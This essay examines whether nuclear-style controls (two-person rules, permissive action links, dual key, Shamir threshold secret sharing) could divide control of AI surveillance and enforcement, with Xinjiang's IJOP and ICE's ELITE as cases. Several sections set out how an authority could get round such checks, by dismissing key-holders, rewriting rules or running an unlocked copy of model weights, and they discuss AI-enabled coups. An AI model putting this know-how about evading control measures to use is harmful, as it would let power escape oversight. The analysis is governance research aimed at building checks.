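# Two-person rules and permissive action links as models for dividing control of AI enforcement

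## The problem of dividing control over AI enforcement

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present, or to act together, for a sensitive operation. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States uses both, along with launch orders that carry proof of who sent them, to keep any lone officer or thief from setting off a nuclear weapon. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to find, track and detain people, and some researchers propose that the most dangerous commands to such systems should also need several people's consent. This would resemble a separation of powers, but whether it would be one depends on who has the authority to consent and who can revoke that authority.

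### A list and an order

On June 25, 2017, Zhu Hailun, then the top security official in the Xinjiang region of western China, wrote a few lines by hand on a confidential bulletin. He wanted Communist Party secretaries and police chiefs in four southern prefectures to step up their examinations of suspects and report the results. The bulletin, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), concerned a data system that compiles lists of suspicious residents. In the week ending that day, the platform had sent local authorities 24,412 names. Officers detained about two-thirds of these people, 706 on criminal grounds and 15,683 in "education and training", the official term for the internment camps. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

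The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the bulletin in November 2019. China's government called the leaked papers "pure fabrication and fake news", but specialists who examined them judged them authentic. The platform draws on checkpoints, facial-recognition cameras and devices that identify nearby phones. It has flagged people for praying daily, travelling abroad or often using the back door of their home.

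Local officers checked the names and reported people who had moved away, phones registered under false names, and dead people's identity cards that others were still using. The regional command responded by pressing harder, describing people who were hard to check as "risks within risks" and complaining of mediocre handling. The bulletin mentions prosecutors and courts as recipients of evidence, and it records no body outside the security hierarchy that had to agree to the detentions. Zhu was a subordinate too. ICIJ traces the whole campaign to an order from President Xi Jinping.

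US immigration enforcement is a current case, though legally a very different one. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) examines ELITE, a tool the data company Palantir developed for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to internal ICE materials, ELITE can map potential deportation targets, assemble a dossier on each and give a confidence score for an address. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent, describes it as a source of "normalized address data" and has decided that it is not a "high impact" system, a label that would bring stricter federal oversight. DHS avoids such labels by arguing that a human reviews what the AI produces. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that this defence rests on a fallacy. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus,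 2026) reports that five ICE officials confirmed the app comes standard on deportation officers' phones, and that one officer said new hires could open it before their background checks had cleared. ICE has also contracted with Palantir for ImmigrationOS, which *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* (Hubbard, 2025) describes as a platform to identify, track and deport suspected noncitizens.

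### Keys, key-holders and separated powers

Both are cases of AI enforcement, in which an authority uses AI systems to monitor, police, punish or apply force. People still make the arrests, but the software influences where they look.

A key-holder is a person, office, organisation or machine whose consent a system requires. A reviewer is a key-holder only if the action cannot go ahead without their agreement. Suppose an ICE officer reads an address score on a phone, finds it convincing and drives to the house. The officer has reviewed the output, but if nobody else had to agree, the system has only one key-holder. ICE has not made public how much further review it requires.

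Nuclear practice is stricter. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on the control of US nuclear weapons, describes a two-person rule under which at least two cleared and certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to spot a wrong step. A permissive action link (PAL) blocks arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. An authenticated order carries codes showing that it comes from the person entitled to give it, though not that it is lawful or wise. Missile and submarine crews also need an enable code from outside before they can launch.

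A separation of powers is broader than a two-person rule. It divides authority so that one body cannot act alone and cannot simply remove the others' power to stop it. Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that a constitution must first give the government enough power over the people it rules and then "oblige it to control itself." AI enforcement helps a government with the first task. For the second, Madison relied on giving each branch the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. A code on a card gives its holder a means to resist but no motive, and the holder may owe a career, or personal safety, to the person asking for the code.

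### The always/never dilemma

The Department of Defense notes that people inside the US nuclear programme speak of an "always/never rule", under which a weapon must work every time it is properly ordered to and must never go off otherwise. These demands conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has lost the code. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) lists both "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use" as failures to guard against.

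Predelegation, the practice of giving subordinates permission in advance to act if the top authority cannot be reached, makes a nuclear weapon more likely to work in a surprise attack but easier for one person to misuse. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that a commander with such permission must hold everything needed to give a legitimate launch order, so no coded lock can prevent the commander from giving one. The commander could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain.

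The same conflict would arise in AI enforcement. Police searching for a kidnapped child at three in the morning will want to run the system even if the second key-holder doesn't answer the phone. An emergency override would let them do so, but whoever controls the override could then run the system alone.

Time pressure, though, is usually much weaker than in the nuclear case. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, which by some estimates leaves the president less than ten to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Few arrests are that urgent, so enforcement can use a slower approval process than a missile force could. Volume is the harder problem. Launch orders are rare, but the Xinjiang platform sent out nearly 3,500 names a day, or one every 25 seconds around the clock. A second official approving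 names at that pace could hardly review each one. Key-holders would probably have to approve something larger, such as a category of suspect, a score above which officers act, or a whole campaign.

Feaver and Geers add civilian control, at a level well beyond what conventional weapons require, as a third demand alongside "always" and "never". A deeper mismatch is that all three demands take the political leadership's authority as given. "Never" means never without proper authorisation, but the worst uses of AI enforcement may be properly authorised. Zhu's instruction came from the responsible official through the usual channel, so a perfect authentication system would have accepted it.

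### Starting, stopping, changing and inspecting

A key can control several different things, and an authority may share one of them while keeping the rest.

Launch codes divide the power to start an action. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes a similar division for military AI, in which orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officials, with possible judicial vetoes.

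Some US nuclear weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead inoperable without violence. The power to stop matters more in AI enforcement than in a launch, because a policing system keeps running after the first order. Stopping also needs a different rule from starting. If five bodies must all agree before a system starts, any one of them can prevent abuse, but if all five must also agree before it stops, any one of them can keep the abuse going over the objections of the other four.

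Anyone who can change the system can often bypass the other key-holders. An engineer might lower the score that triggers a visit, add a new category of suspect, retrain the model, or edit the list of people whose approval counts. A court's earlier approval would then cover a system the court never saw. Forethought recommends separation of duties, where different human teams control different stages of development, and having more than one person review all code. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keeping copies in several safe places, so that later tampering can be detected.

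Key-holders who can't inspect a system have to guess whether to block it, though inspection alone blocks nothing. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public record of ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy or human-review safeguards. According to Loftus, the government never published the legally required privacy assessment. A judge who had full power to halt ELITE, but only the public record to go on, would struggle to identify what to stop.

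### Restraint on subordinates and restraint at the top

The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, even though some of the most elaborate locks in the world protect them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no one's concurrence, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The president's codes prove identity. Officers must follow legal orders, but doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

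The two-person rule, the PAL and the authenticated order therefore restrain subordinates and make the president's control more exclusive, since nobody else can fire the weapons. If the same controls were applied unchanged to AI enforcement, they would stop a corrupt officer from tracking a former spouse but would not stop a head of government from tracking the opposition. They might even help the head of government, because lower officials could no longer use or withhold the system on their own initiative.

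Whether an arrangement also restrains the authority that owns the system depends on who can replace the key-holders, rewrite the rule or rebuild the machine.

The simplest way for a leader to get around divided control is to replace a key-holder who refuses to cooperate. If the leader can dismiss one key-holder and appoint a more willing one the next day, the safeguard delays the leader by only a day. AI could shorten that delay where it takes over the work of staff who might have refused.

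A rule is easy to change or avoid when the agency it restricts also writes or interprets it. DHS, which uses ELITE, decided that the system falls outside the category with stricter safeguards. The US rules on autonomous weapons are a Defense Department directive. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that this directive could be rescinded at any point. A statute is harder to change, and a constitution is harder still.

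Rebuilding means making or obtaining a copy that has no lock. For an AI system, this mainly requires the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A state that keeps the weights in its own data centre can therefore in principle remove an approval step, however good the cryptography around it. Nuclear locks have the same limit, since the government agency that builds US warheads also removes their control features when it dismantles them.

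Forethought concedes much of this, acknowledging that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It answers that one person could not remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement, and that others become harder to remove as they become established. That seems right, since a check that a leader can abolish only slowly and in public protects more than one they can abolish with a phone call. But the protection then depends on courts, legislators or suppliers noticing and objecting, and the lock's role is to give them time to do so.

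### An authority without rivals

People can object to an authority without living under it. Other states can publish evidence, penalize it and take in people who leave, so the problem is hardest where no other state exists.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom sees advantages in such an agency, which could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination. But if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation does too. When an ordinary state turns bad, other states may outcompete it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies serve as a model for reformers. In a bad singleton, Bostrom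 writes, these protective mechanisms "would not operate". Surveillance and other security technologies might also make a bad singleton permanent.

Outside rivals are an unreliable check even now. China had many in 2017, but they could do very little to stop the camps in Xinjiang. Journalists and researchers worked out that the camps existed from satellite images, procurement documents and witnesses, and Xinjiang's governor acknowledged a system of "vocational training institutions" in October 2018, more than a year after Zhu's note. The outside world had therefore gained some ability to inspect what China was doing, but under a single global authority it would not have had even the satellites.

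The definition also limits how control of such an authority can be divided. If an independent body could block its decisions, the authority would not be the single highest agency. Any division therefore has to be inside it, among parts that jointly make up the highest agency and cannot dissolve one another. A world republic with separate branches might qualify, but a world executive with a two-key procedure for its police would not. The auditors, the judges and the engineers who maintain the two-key system would all answer to the same office, which could defeat every check with one order.

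### Evidence from neighbouring cases

No government appears to have announced an AI enforcement system under a full split-key arrangement, in which the powers to start, stop, change and inspect it are all divided among bodies that the authority cannot remove. A firmer statement is impossible because of secrecy. The campaign group Privacy International found in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies use advanced processing almost entirely in secret. Public information suggests that work on dividing control is at an early stage. Forethought lists multi-party authorisation for autonomous weapons among the ideas it would like more people to develop, and describes democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force as "currently not in place".

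The evidence therefore comes from neighbouring cases. The nuclear evidence includes design records, incidents in which locks and procedures failed, and political crises over who held the codes, but it all concerns a weapon that governments hope never to use. Mathematics can show how many holders of a divided key must cooperate, but whether those holders will be independent people is a question for political theory. Experiments on second checkers help show how attentive people are in that role. Finance, elections and the internet's infrastructure already use split keys, but their operators do not command a police force. For AI itself, there are engineering proposals and cases in which officials, suppliers and models refused an order, sometimes without holding a formal key.

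## How nuclear arsenals divide control

### The sentry on the runway

The permissive action link grew out of a problem in sharing nuclear weapons with allies. By 1960 the United States had sent nuclear weapons to bases across Western Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required the United States to keep custody of them until war came, so a few Americans guarded bombs and missiles that foreign crews would fly or fire.

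Late that year members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme for Congress, toured 15 of these installations in eight countries. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was their scientific adviser. On one runway they found an aircraft on alert, carrying live nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it." Retellings differ on the details, and at least one leaves open whether the aircraft was German or Turkish.

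Little had changed sixteen months later, in April 1962, when officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the warheads, surveyed ten allied facilities. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a State Department observer's account, reports that the American custodians at the Air Force sites carried pistols only to protect themselves, did not control the gates, and relied on allied soldiers to deal with any intruder. Allied forces, he wrote, "could easily help themselves" to assembled weapons without American consent, and no effective plan existed to stop them. Government lawyers had defended the arrangement in August 1961, partly on the ground that Americans controlled access.

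Agnew already knew of a part that might help. Earlier in 1960, two engineers from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear components of US weapons, had briefed him on an electrical switch that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces the switch to Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer who was working on preventing accidents and was not thinking about allies. Many weapons carried sensors that kept them switched off until they detected the acceleration of a launch or the fall of a bomb. These sensors would not work for a demolition charge, which stays where soldiers put it, so Wilkes used the pulses as an artificial signal instead. After the European trip, Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a weapon off until someone supplied the code.

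The armed services were much less keen. Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961, and some of their reports favoured no hardware at all because they held that guards and procedures were enough. The services also objected to the device's first name, Prescribed Action Link, and had it changed to Permissive Action Link. Stevens calls the change "subtle but critical" in a quarrel between civilians and soldiers over who controlled the weapons. When the first devices reached Europe, their batteries and chargers had problems, and some officers complained that civilians had forced equipment on them that made their missions more likely to fail. Stevens was still hearing this complaint from serving and retired officers decades later.

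### What Kennedy ordered

According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for permissive action links (PALs) were under way. Kennedy had wondered whether American control of the weapons complied with the law.

His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty, in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock could stop a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power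 that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures partly met the first aim, while the fourth would need new devices that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with it. He believed the equipment then available would give "probably decisive" protection against a psychotic and deter military units from acting alone. His review did not cover the legal and political question.

Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest would have put locks on the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and on bombs for allied aircraft on alert, for about $3 million, by June 1963. The largest would have covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces and on US aircraft carriers in European waters, for about $23 million, by August 1964.

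Kennedy chose the largest option on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, which covered weapons in American hands as well as those that allies would use. He also told the AEC to begin urgent research on more advanced devices. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the decision, although it worried about fitting devices to every weapon system before anyone had operated them. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for national resources.

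Even so, the work took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. In 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons in Europe still had no PALs, and installing them took another two years. In 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap.

### Two governments, two keys

Before PALs, the United States and its allies relied on dual key, an arrangement in which two governments must both consent before anyone can use a weapon. The Thor missiles that Britain hosted between 1958 and 1963 are the usual example. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles and the United States kept custody of the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a launch by withholding its key.

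The April 1962 survey describes a similar arrangement for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. Three missiles stood upright at each launch position with warheads attached, ready to fire within 15 minutes. The American officer on duty in the launch van wore three keys, one for each missile. Nobody could fuel a missile and prepare it for firing without its key. The host country's officer knew the combination of a safe that held a separate firing key, and he was to take that key out only on an authenticated order from NATO's European headquarters.

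The two sides also watched each other. Allied soldiers helped enforce the rule that no American could be alone with a weapon, which made the two-person rule partly international. The Americans could not reach a Jupiter warhead, even to remove or destroy it in an emergency, unless the host's crew lowered the missile to the ground. The State Department observer concluded that American custody of the Jupiters was "essentially symbolic".

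Dual key comes closer to a separation of powers than any other arrangement for controlling nuclear weapons. The two officers in an ordinary two-person team have the same commander, who can replace either of them. Under dual key, one officer was British and the other American, and neither government could dismiss the other's officer. But each veto applied only to the missiles at the dual-key sites. If Britain refused to fire a Thor missile, the United States could still attack the same target with a bomber from Nebraska. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive, but even that would have given it no control over the rest of the American arsenal.

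NATO later divided the orders as well as the keys. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its manual on weapon safety, NATO commanders send permission for the mission to the allied unit that will deliver the weapon. American commanders separately send permission to transfer and release the weapon to the US unit that guards it. The US unit hands over the weapon only after valid orders have come through both channels.

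PALs strengthened the American side of this arrangement. An allied battalion could overpower an American soldier and take his key, but it could not so easily obtain a code he had never known. The host country kept its veto, since its pilots could still refuse to fly, but it gained no comparable lock against the United States.

### From combination locks to Category F

The earliest PALs were mechanical tumbler locks, much like those on a safe. Some later versions allowed split knowledge, in which two people each knew half of the combination, so neither could open the lock alone. Sandia's electromechanical switches came next, and the government sorted them into categories, which appear in public lists as A, B, C, D and F.

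| Type | Code | Reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three to five digits, depending on the account | Mechanical; some versions split the number between two people |
| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | For missiles such as the Pershing; the crew unlocked it on the ground with a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | For bombs; aircrew could unlock it from the cockpit; operators could check or change the code; later models limited wrong tries |
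| Category C | Six digits | Limited tries; possibly just a later version of B |
| Category D | Six digits | Several codes for different groups of weapons, with others for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to D, with a longer code and at least some electronics |

The longer codes were harder to guess. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, a six-digit code a million and a twelve-digit code a trillion. Length matters less once a device limits wrong tries, because an intruder can no longer work through the list. According to a declassified Energy Department description, Category D accepted six unlock codes, any of which would allow arming, so a single random guess would have had six chances in a million of success.

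The extra codes also let a headquarters unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. For exercises, it could use a training code that drew a realistic response from the device without unlocking the weapon. With a four-digit Category A switch, commanders could only choose whether to release its one code.

The hardest improvement was making a weapon disable itself when tampered with, and the laboratories argued over it. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the rival of Los Alamos, wanted a joint report by the weapons laboratories to press for a highly tamper-resistant PAL. Stevens, who was coordinating the report for Sandia, thought Livermore's wording pushed the idea too hard and tried to take it out. He ended up with a single mild sentence saying that such techniques "should be investigated". After Kennedy's memorandum, the AEC gave Sandia the main responsibility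 for the work, and Sandia built on Livermore's ideas. Outside analysts in the 1980s described Category D and F devices that would make the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilt it if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to interfere with the device.

The 1996 manual confirms that US weapons can have command disablement and also active protection systems, which may detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead. A declassified record confirms the code lengths of categories A and D. The internal designs remain secret, and published ideas about scrambled wiring or encrypted timing signals are guesses by people outside the programme.

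Estimates of how well the devices would hold up also rest partly on inference. The analysts of the 1980s believed that a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate a modern weapon without the code. The official definition of a PAL is more cautious, describing devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. In old age, Agnew held that people with unlimited access and enough time could get past any such device. His view fits better with the official wording, which treats the lock as a way to give guards and recovery teams more time.

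By about 2005, the strongest locks were on the weapons closest to the problem that locks were introduced to solve. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) lists Category F devices, the strongest type, on the three bomb models designed for fighter-bombers, the kind of aircraft that NATO allies fly. It lists Category D devices on the bombs and cruise missiles of the long-range bombers, and "unknown" for warheads on silo-based and submarine missiles.

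### One Minuteman order, step by step

Minuteman missiles came under coded control for a different reason. They sit in silos in the American interior, where no foreign pilot is involved, but officials worried about a launch by accident or by a few Americans acting on their own. In September 1961, a committee under the scientist James Fletcher concluded in the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) that the Defense Department's safety directive was inadequate for such a highly automated weapon. The committee recommended a "launch enable system", separate from the network that carried launch commands, which would keep every missile disabled until an order to enable it arrived over the military's main alert system.

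The committee also found that codes were handled inconsistently between the launch control centres and the silos, and it asked for two-man control throughout. It wanted the Air Force to study how much involving more people, perhaps at other locations, would improve safety. It recommended a simple barrier to stop the two launch officers from seeing each other during a launch, presumably to make it harder for one to pressure or signal to the other. It also asked for research into how confinement and repeated false alarms affected the crews.

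In August 1963 the Defense Department put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles until a feasibility study was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Elliott repeats a disputed story that Strategic Air Command later set all the Minuteman codes to zeros. The 1996 manual calls the missile's coded control a Positive Enable System and classes it as a feature of the missile system, whereas a PAL is part of the warhead.

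An order to fire would begin with the president. The president's codes prove identity but do not unlock any weapon. The military command then sends an Emergency Action Message, the coded order that authorises the use of nuclear weapons. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that proof of the order's validity travels with it down the chain of command, almost to the weapon.

The message reaches a launch control centre, an underground capsule with two officers on duty. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War procedure at Delta One, a centre in South Dakota that is now a museum. An alarm sounds and a coded message comes over the speaker. The two officers check that it is authentic, then unlock a safe above the deputy's console and take one launch key each. The commander reads the code aloud one character at a time while the deputy checks and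 repeats it.

The crew must also enable the missile. *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's Air Force account of the current Minuteman III, quotes an officer in charge of codes who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The codes come from US Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government.

The officers then turn their keys together. At Delta One the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to work both. In the arrangement Wiese describes, the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same time. Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018) that equipment as well as regulation enforces the two-person rule in the silos.

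The crew's actions produce one vote, and a launch requires two. The second comes from another crew in a different centre or from an airborne command post. When the second vote arrives at Delta One, the display shows a launch in process, gas generators push open the 80-ton silo doors, and up to ten missiles launch. The crew's part would have taken less than five minutes.

Each of these steps addresses a different failure, but none tests whether a valid order is wise. Presidential identification guards against someone impersonating the president, and message authentication guards against a false order issued further down the chain of command. A crew that has received no order cannot launch because it lacks the enable code. The key turn stops one officer from launching alone, and the second vote stops two officers who have conspired or made the same mistake.

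### How one crew can object, and how others can overrule it

A launch crew can resist a launch in two ways. One officer can refuse to turn a key, which prevents that crew from voting to launch. The crew can also send an inhibit command, which instructs the missiles not to accept a launch that another centre has started. It is useful if another crew tries to launch without authorization, and it appears to give one centre a veto over its neighbours.

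The veto doesn't last. Wiese explains that several centres can together override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, and sees this as an advantage because it stops a single crew from defeating the president's order. A Minuteman squadron has five launch control centres, and any two crews can supply the votes to launch, so four of the five would have to refuse to prevent a launch just by not voting. Even that might not be enough, because the missiles can be set to take radio commands from an airborne command post, which could launch them if every crew on the ground were compromised or, presumably, unwilling.

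The designers faced the always/never dilemma: weapons must always work when their use is authorised and never otherwise. If any crew could permanently stop a launch, one saboteur could disarm a squadron, and an enemy would need only to destroy one launch centre or bribe its crew. The designers therefore accepted a temporary veto as protection against error but let the larger group of crews override it. They assumed that the larger group would be right because it would be following orders.

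The Air Force applies the same assumption when it chooses the people. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, supervisors monitor the mental and physical fitness of everyone with access to nuclear weapons. Wiese reports that the program helps to weed out those more likely to launch without the president's order and also those "less likely to turn keys when ordered." The same employer has therefore selected both members of a launch crew for their willingness to act on a valid order. They are independent enough to catch a colleague's breakdown or a misheard code, but they can't be relied on to restrain the president, because the Air Force tries to screen out people who would.

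Bombers had a smaller version of the same system. In the early 1960s, Sandia engineers worried that arming a bomb was too easy, so the Air Force added a separate cockpit switch. The switch required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release the weapon, according to the National Security Archive's guide to the Stevens history (2022).

### Submarines, Russia and Pakistan

The US Navy mostly did without PALs at sea. A submarine runs little risk of capture and carries no foreign crew, and messages reach it slowly and unreliably. For weapons on its ships, the Navy long preferred a removable part that the local commander would keep until the decision to fire. It rejected this for submarine missiles because fitting the part would have delayed a launch. Missile submarines relied instead on several keys held by different people and on procedures that involved much of the crew. A safety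 review of the Polaris A-3 missile nevertheless found that a knowledgeable crew member might be able to cause an unauthorised launch, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In the late 1990s it began to add a coded control to the submarine fleet as well.

For several decades, launching missiles from an American submarine required many people to cooperate but no unlocking code from Washington. A bomb in Germany required a code from headquarters, but one person might have been able to enter it. How many people must cooperate and where the code is kept are therefore separate choices for a government.

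The Soviet Union seems to have relied more on people. When the United States offered to share PAL technology in 1971, Soviet officials were not interested. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, later wrote that they relied on layers of people watching one another. A former Soviet general has implied that technical controls existed at some point, so the contrast may be less sharp than Reed suggests. The Soviet state could also use political officers and a large security service to supervise its missile crews, though these were no more likely than a PAL to restrain the leadership.

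There is even less public evidence about Pakistan. In an interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project (2005), Agnew recalled asking a Pakistani brigadier how his country kept control of its weapons. The brigadier answered that it stored the warheads apart from the missiles. Separate storage divides control physically, because whoever holds the missile needs the cooperation of whoever holds the warhead. Agnew disliked the arrangement because, he said, a man with a pickup truck could carry off a warhead stored on its own. This account is one retired American's memory of a conversation with one officer, and Pakistan's practice may have been different then or have changed since.

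### Where the code is kept

A permissive action link (PAL) responds to a code and cannot detect whether a second person is present, so one person who knows the whole code and can reach the weapon could unlock it alone. The official definition in the 1996 manual refers to coded inputs but not to a number of people. The requirement for a second person comes from the two-person rule, with its guards and witnesses. People often describe PALs as locks that need several people to open them, which is accurate for the combination locks with split knowledge and for the whole chain of control around a Minuteman, but not for PALs in general.

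Sandia's October 1961 report on weapon safety, which the National Security Archive has published, recommended a two-man rule and, as an additional measure, coded controls. Sandia treated the two as separate from the beginning, and an arsenal could have adopted either one without the other.

A PAL mainly determines which level of command can release the weapon. In 1962, Wiesner told Kennedy that the numbers that unlock it could be held "at any echelon of command". If the American custodian beside the weapon had them, the unit would be as ready to fire as it had been before the lock was installed, and no better controlled. If a higher headquarters had them, the custodian would have to wait for a message, and the decision would rest with headquarters.

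Elliott describes how the always/never dilemma applies to deciding where to hold the codes. If one command centre holds them all, its loss could make every locked weapon useless, but codes held further down the chain are more likely to leak or be misused. The PAL codes seem to have spread fairly widely through the command system, though not to the officers in charge of individual weapons, while a much smaller group held the codes that authorise an attack. The government therefore tolerates somewhat looser central control so that a surprise attack cannot disarm the country.

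Sandia insisted on separating safety devices, which prevent accidents, from use control, and the two were meant to operate at different times. According to Stevens, its engineers wanted a safety switch to close as late as possible, after the weapon was irrevocably on its way to the target. They wanted the PAL to stay locked until a proper order and then open as soon as practicable, so that the forces would be ready.

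None of this makes the locks a mistake. They dealt with the danger that Agnew saw on the runway, and most people would rather have a president in control of a hydrogen bomb than the pilot carrying it. But they also tighten the leadership's hold on the weapons. With a PAL on the bomb, an American custodian who favours an attack can no longer help to start one without the code. The PAL gives no new power to a custodian who thinks a release order is insane, who can still only try to keep the weapon from the pilot, as he could before.

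The armed services came to accept PALs partly because the locks let commanders scatter weapons to more sites in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, while still deciding when anyone could use them. An authority that fitted similar locks to its AI enforcement systems might likewise trust local offices with powerful surveillance tools that it would otherwise have withheld.

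## What mathematics and political theory say about splitting a power

For some of the combination locks on American weapons in Europe, two people each held half of the code. Neither knew the whole code, but someone who knows half of a six-digit code has only a thousand combinations left to try instead of a million. If either person died or lost their half, nobody could open the lock. Cryptographers have since found a way to divide a code that avoids both problems. Economists and political scientists have separately studied a harder problem, which is how people use a power to refuse.

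### Shares that reveal nothing on their own

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock, so the scientists would need 462 locks and each would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number instead. He called it a threshold scheme, in which any k of n key-holders can act together but fewer cannot. The cabinet would be 6-of-11.

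The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that numbers wrap around after 10 as hours do on a clock. The dealer works out the height of the line at three positions:

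- f(1) = 7 + 3 = 10
- f(2) = 7 + 6 = 13, which wraps around to 2
- f(3) = 7 + 9 = 16, which wraps around to 5

Each person gets one share (10, 2 or 5) and its position. The secret is the height of the line at position zero, which the dealer gives to nobody.

Any two people can work out the line's value at position 0, which is 7. Between positions 1 and 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives 7. The people with 2 and 5 also find a slope of 3, and subtracting it twice from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The people with 10 and 5 see a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is 3 and they also get 7.

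A single share contains no information about the secret. For the person holding 10, a secret of 0 would need a slope of 10, a secret of 4 would need a slope of 6, and so on. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A faster computer would not change this.

For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve with more bends. Three points determine a parabola, and *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) uses one to divide a secret among five friends so that any three can recover it. If two friends lost their shares and a thief stole copies of two of the remaining three, the owner could still recover the secret but the thief could not. This eases the always/never dilemma, whereas spare copies of an ordinary code make loss less likely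 but theft more likely.

People need not hold equal numbers of shares. Shamir describes a company in which signing a cheque takes three shares. An ordinary executive gets one share, a vice-president gets two and the president gets three, so the president can sign alone. The proof that too few shares reveal nothing also holds here, so a threshold scheme can be mathematically sound and still give one person sole authority.

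### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, three company executives put their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the secret signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection. But the whole key briefly exists in one place, so an engineer who had altered the machine beforehand could save a copy and sign later cheques without anyone's card.

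In threshold signing, each key-holder uses a share of the key to make part of a signature, and the parts combine into a whole signature without anyone assembling the key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates this in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* with RSA, a common type of digital signature in which the signer raises the message to a secret power.

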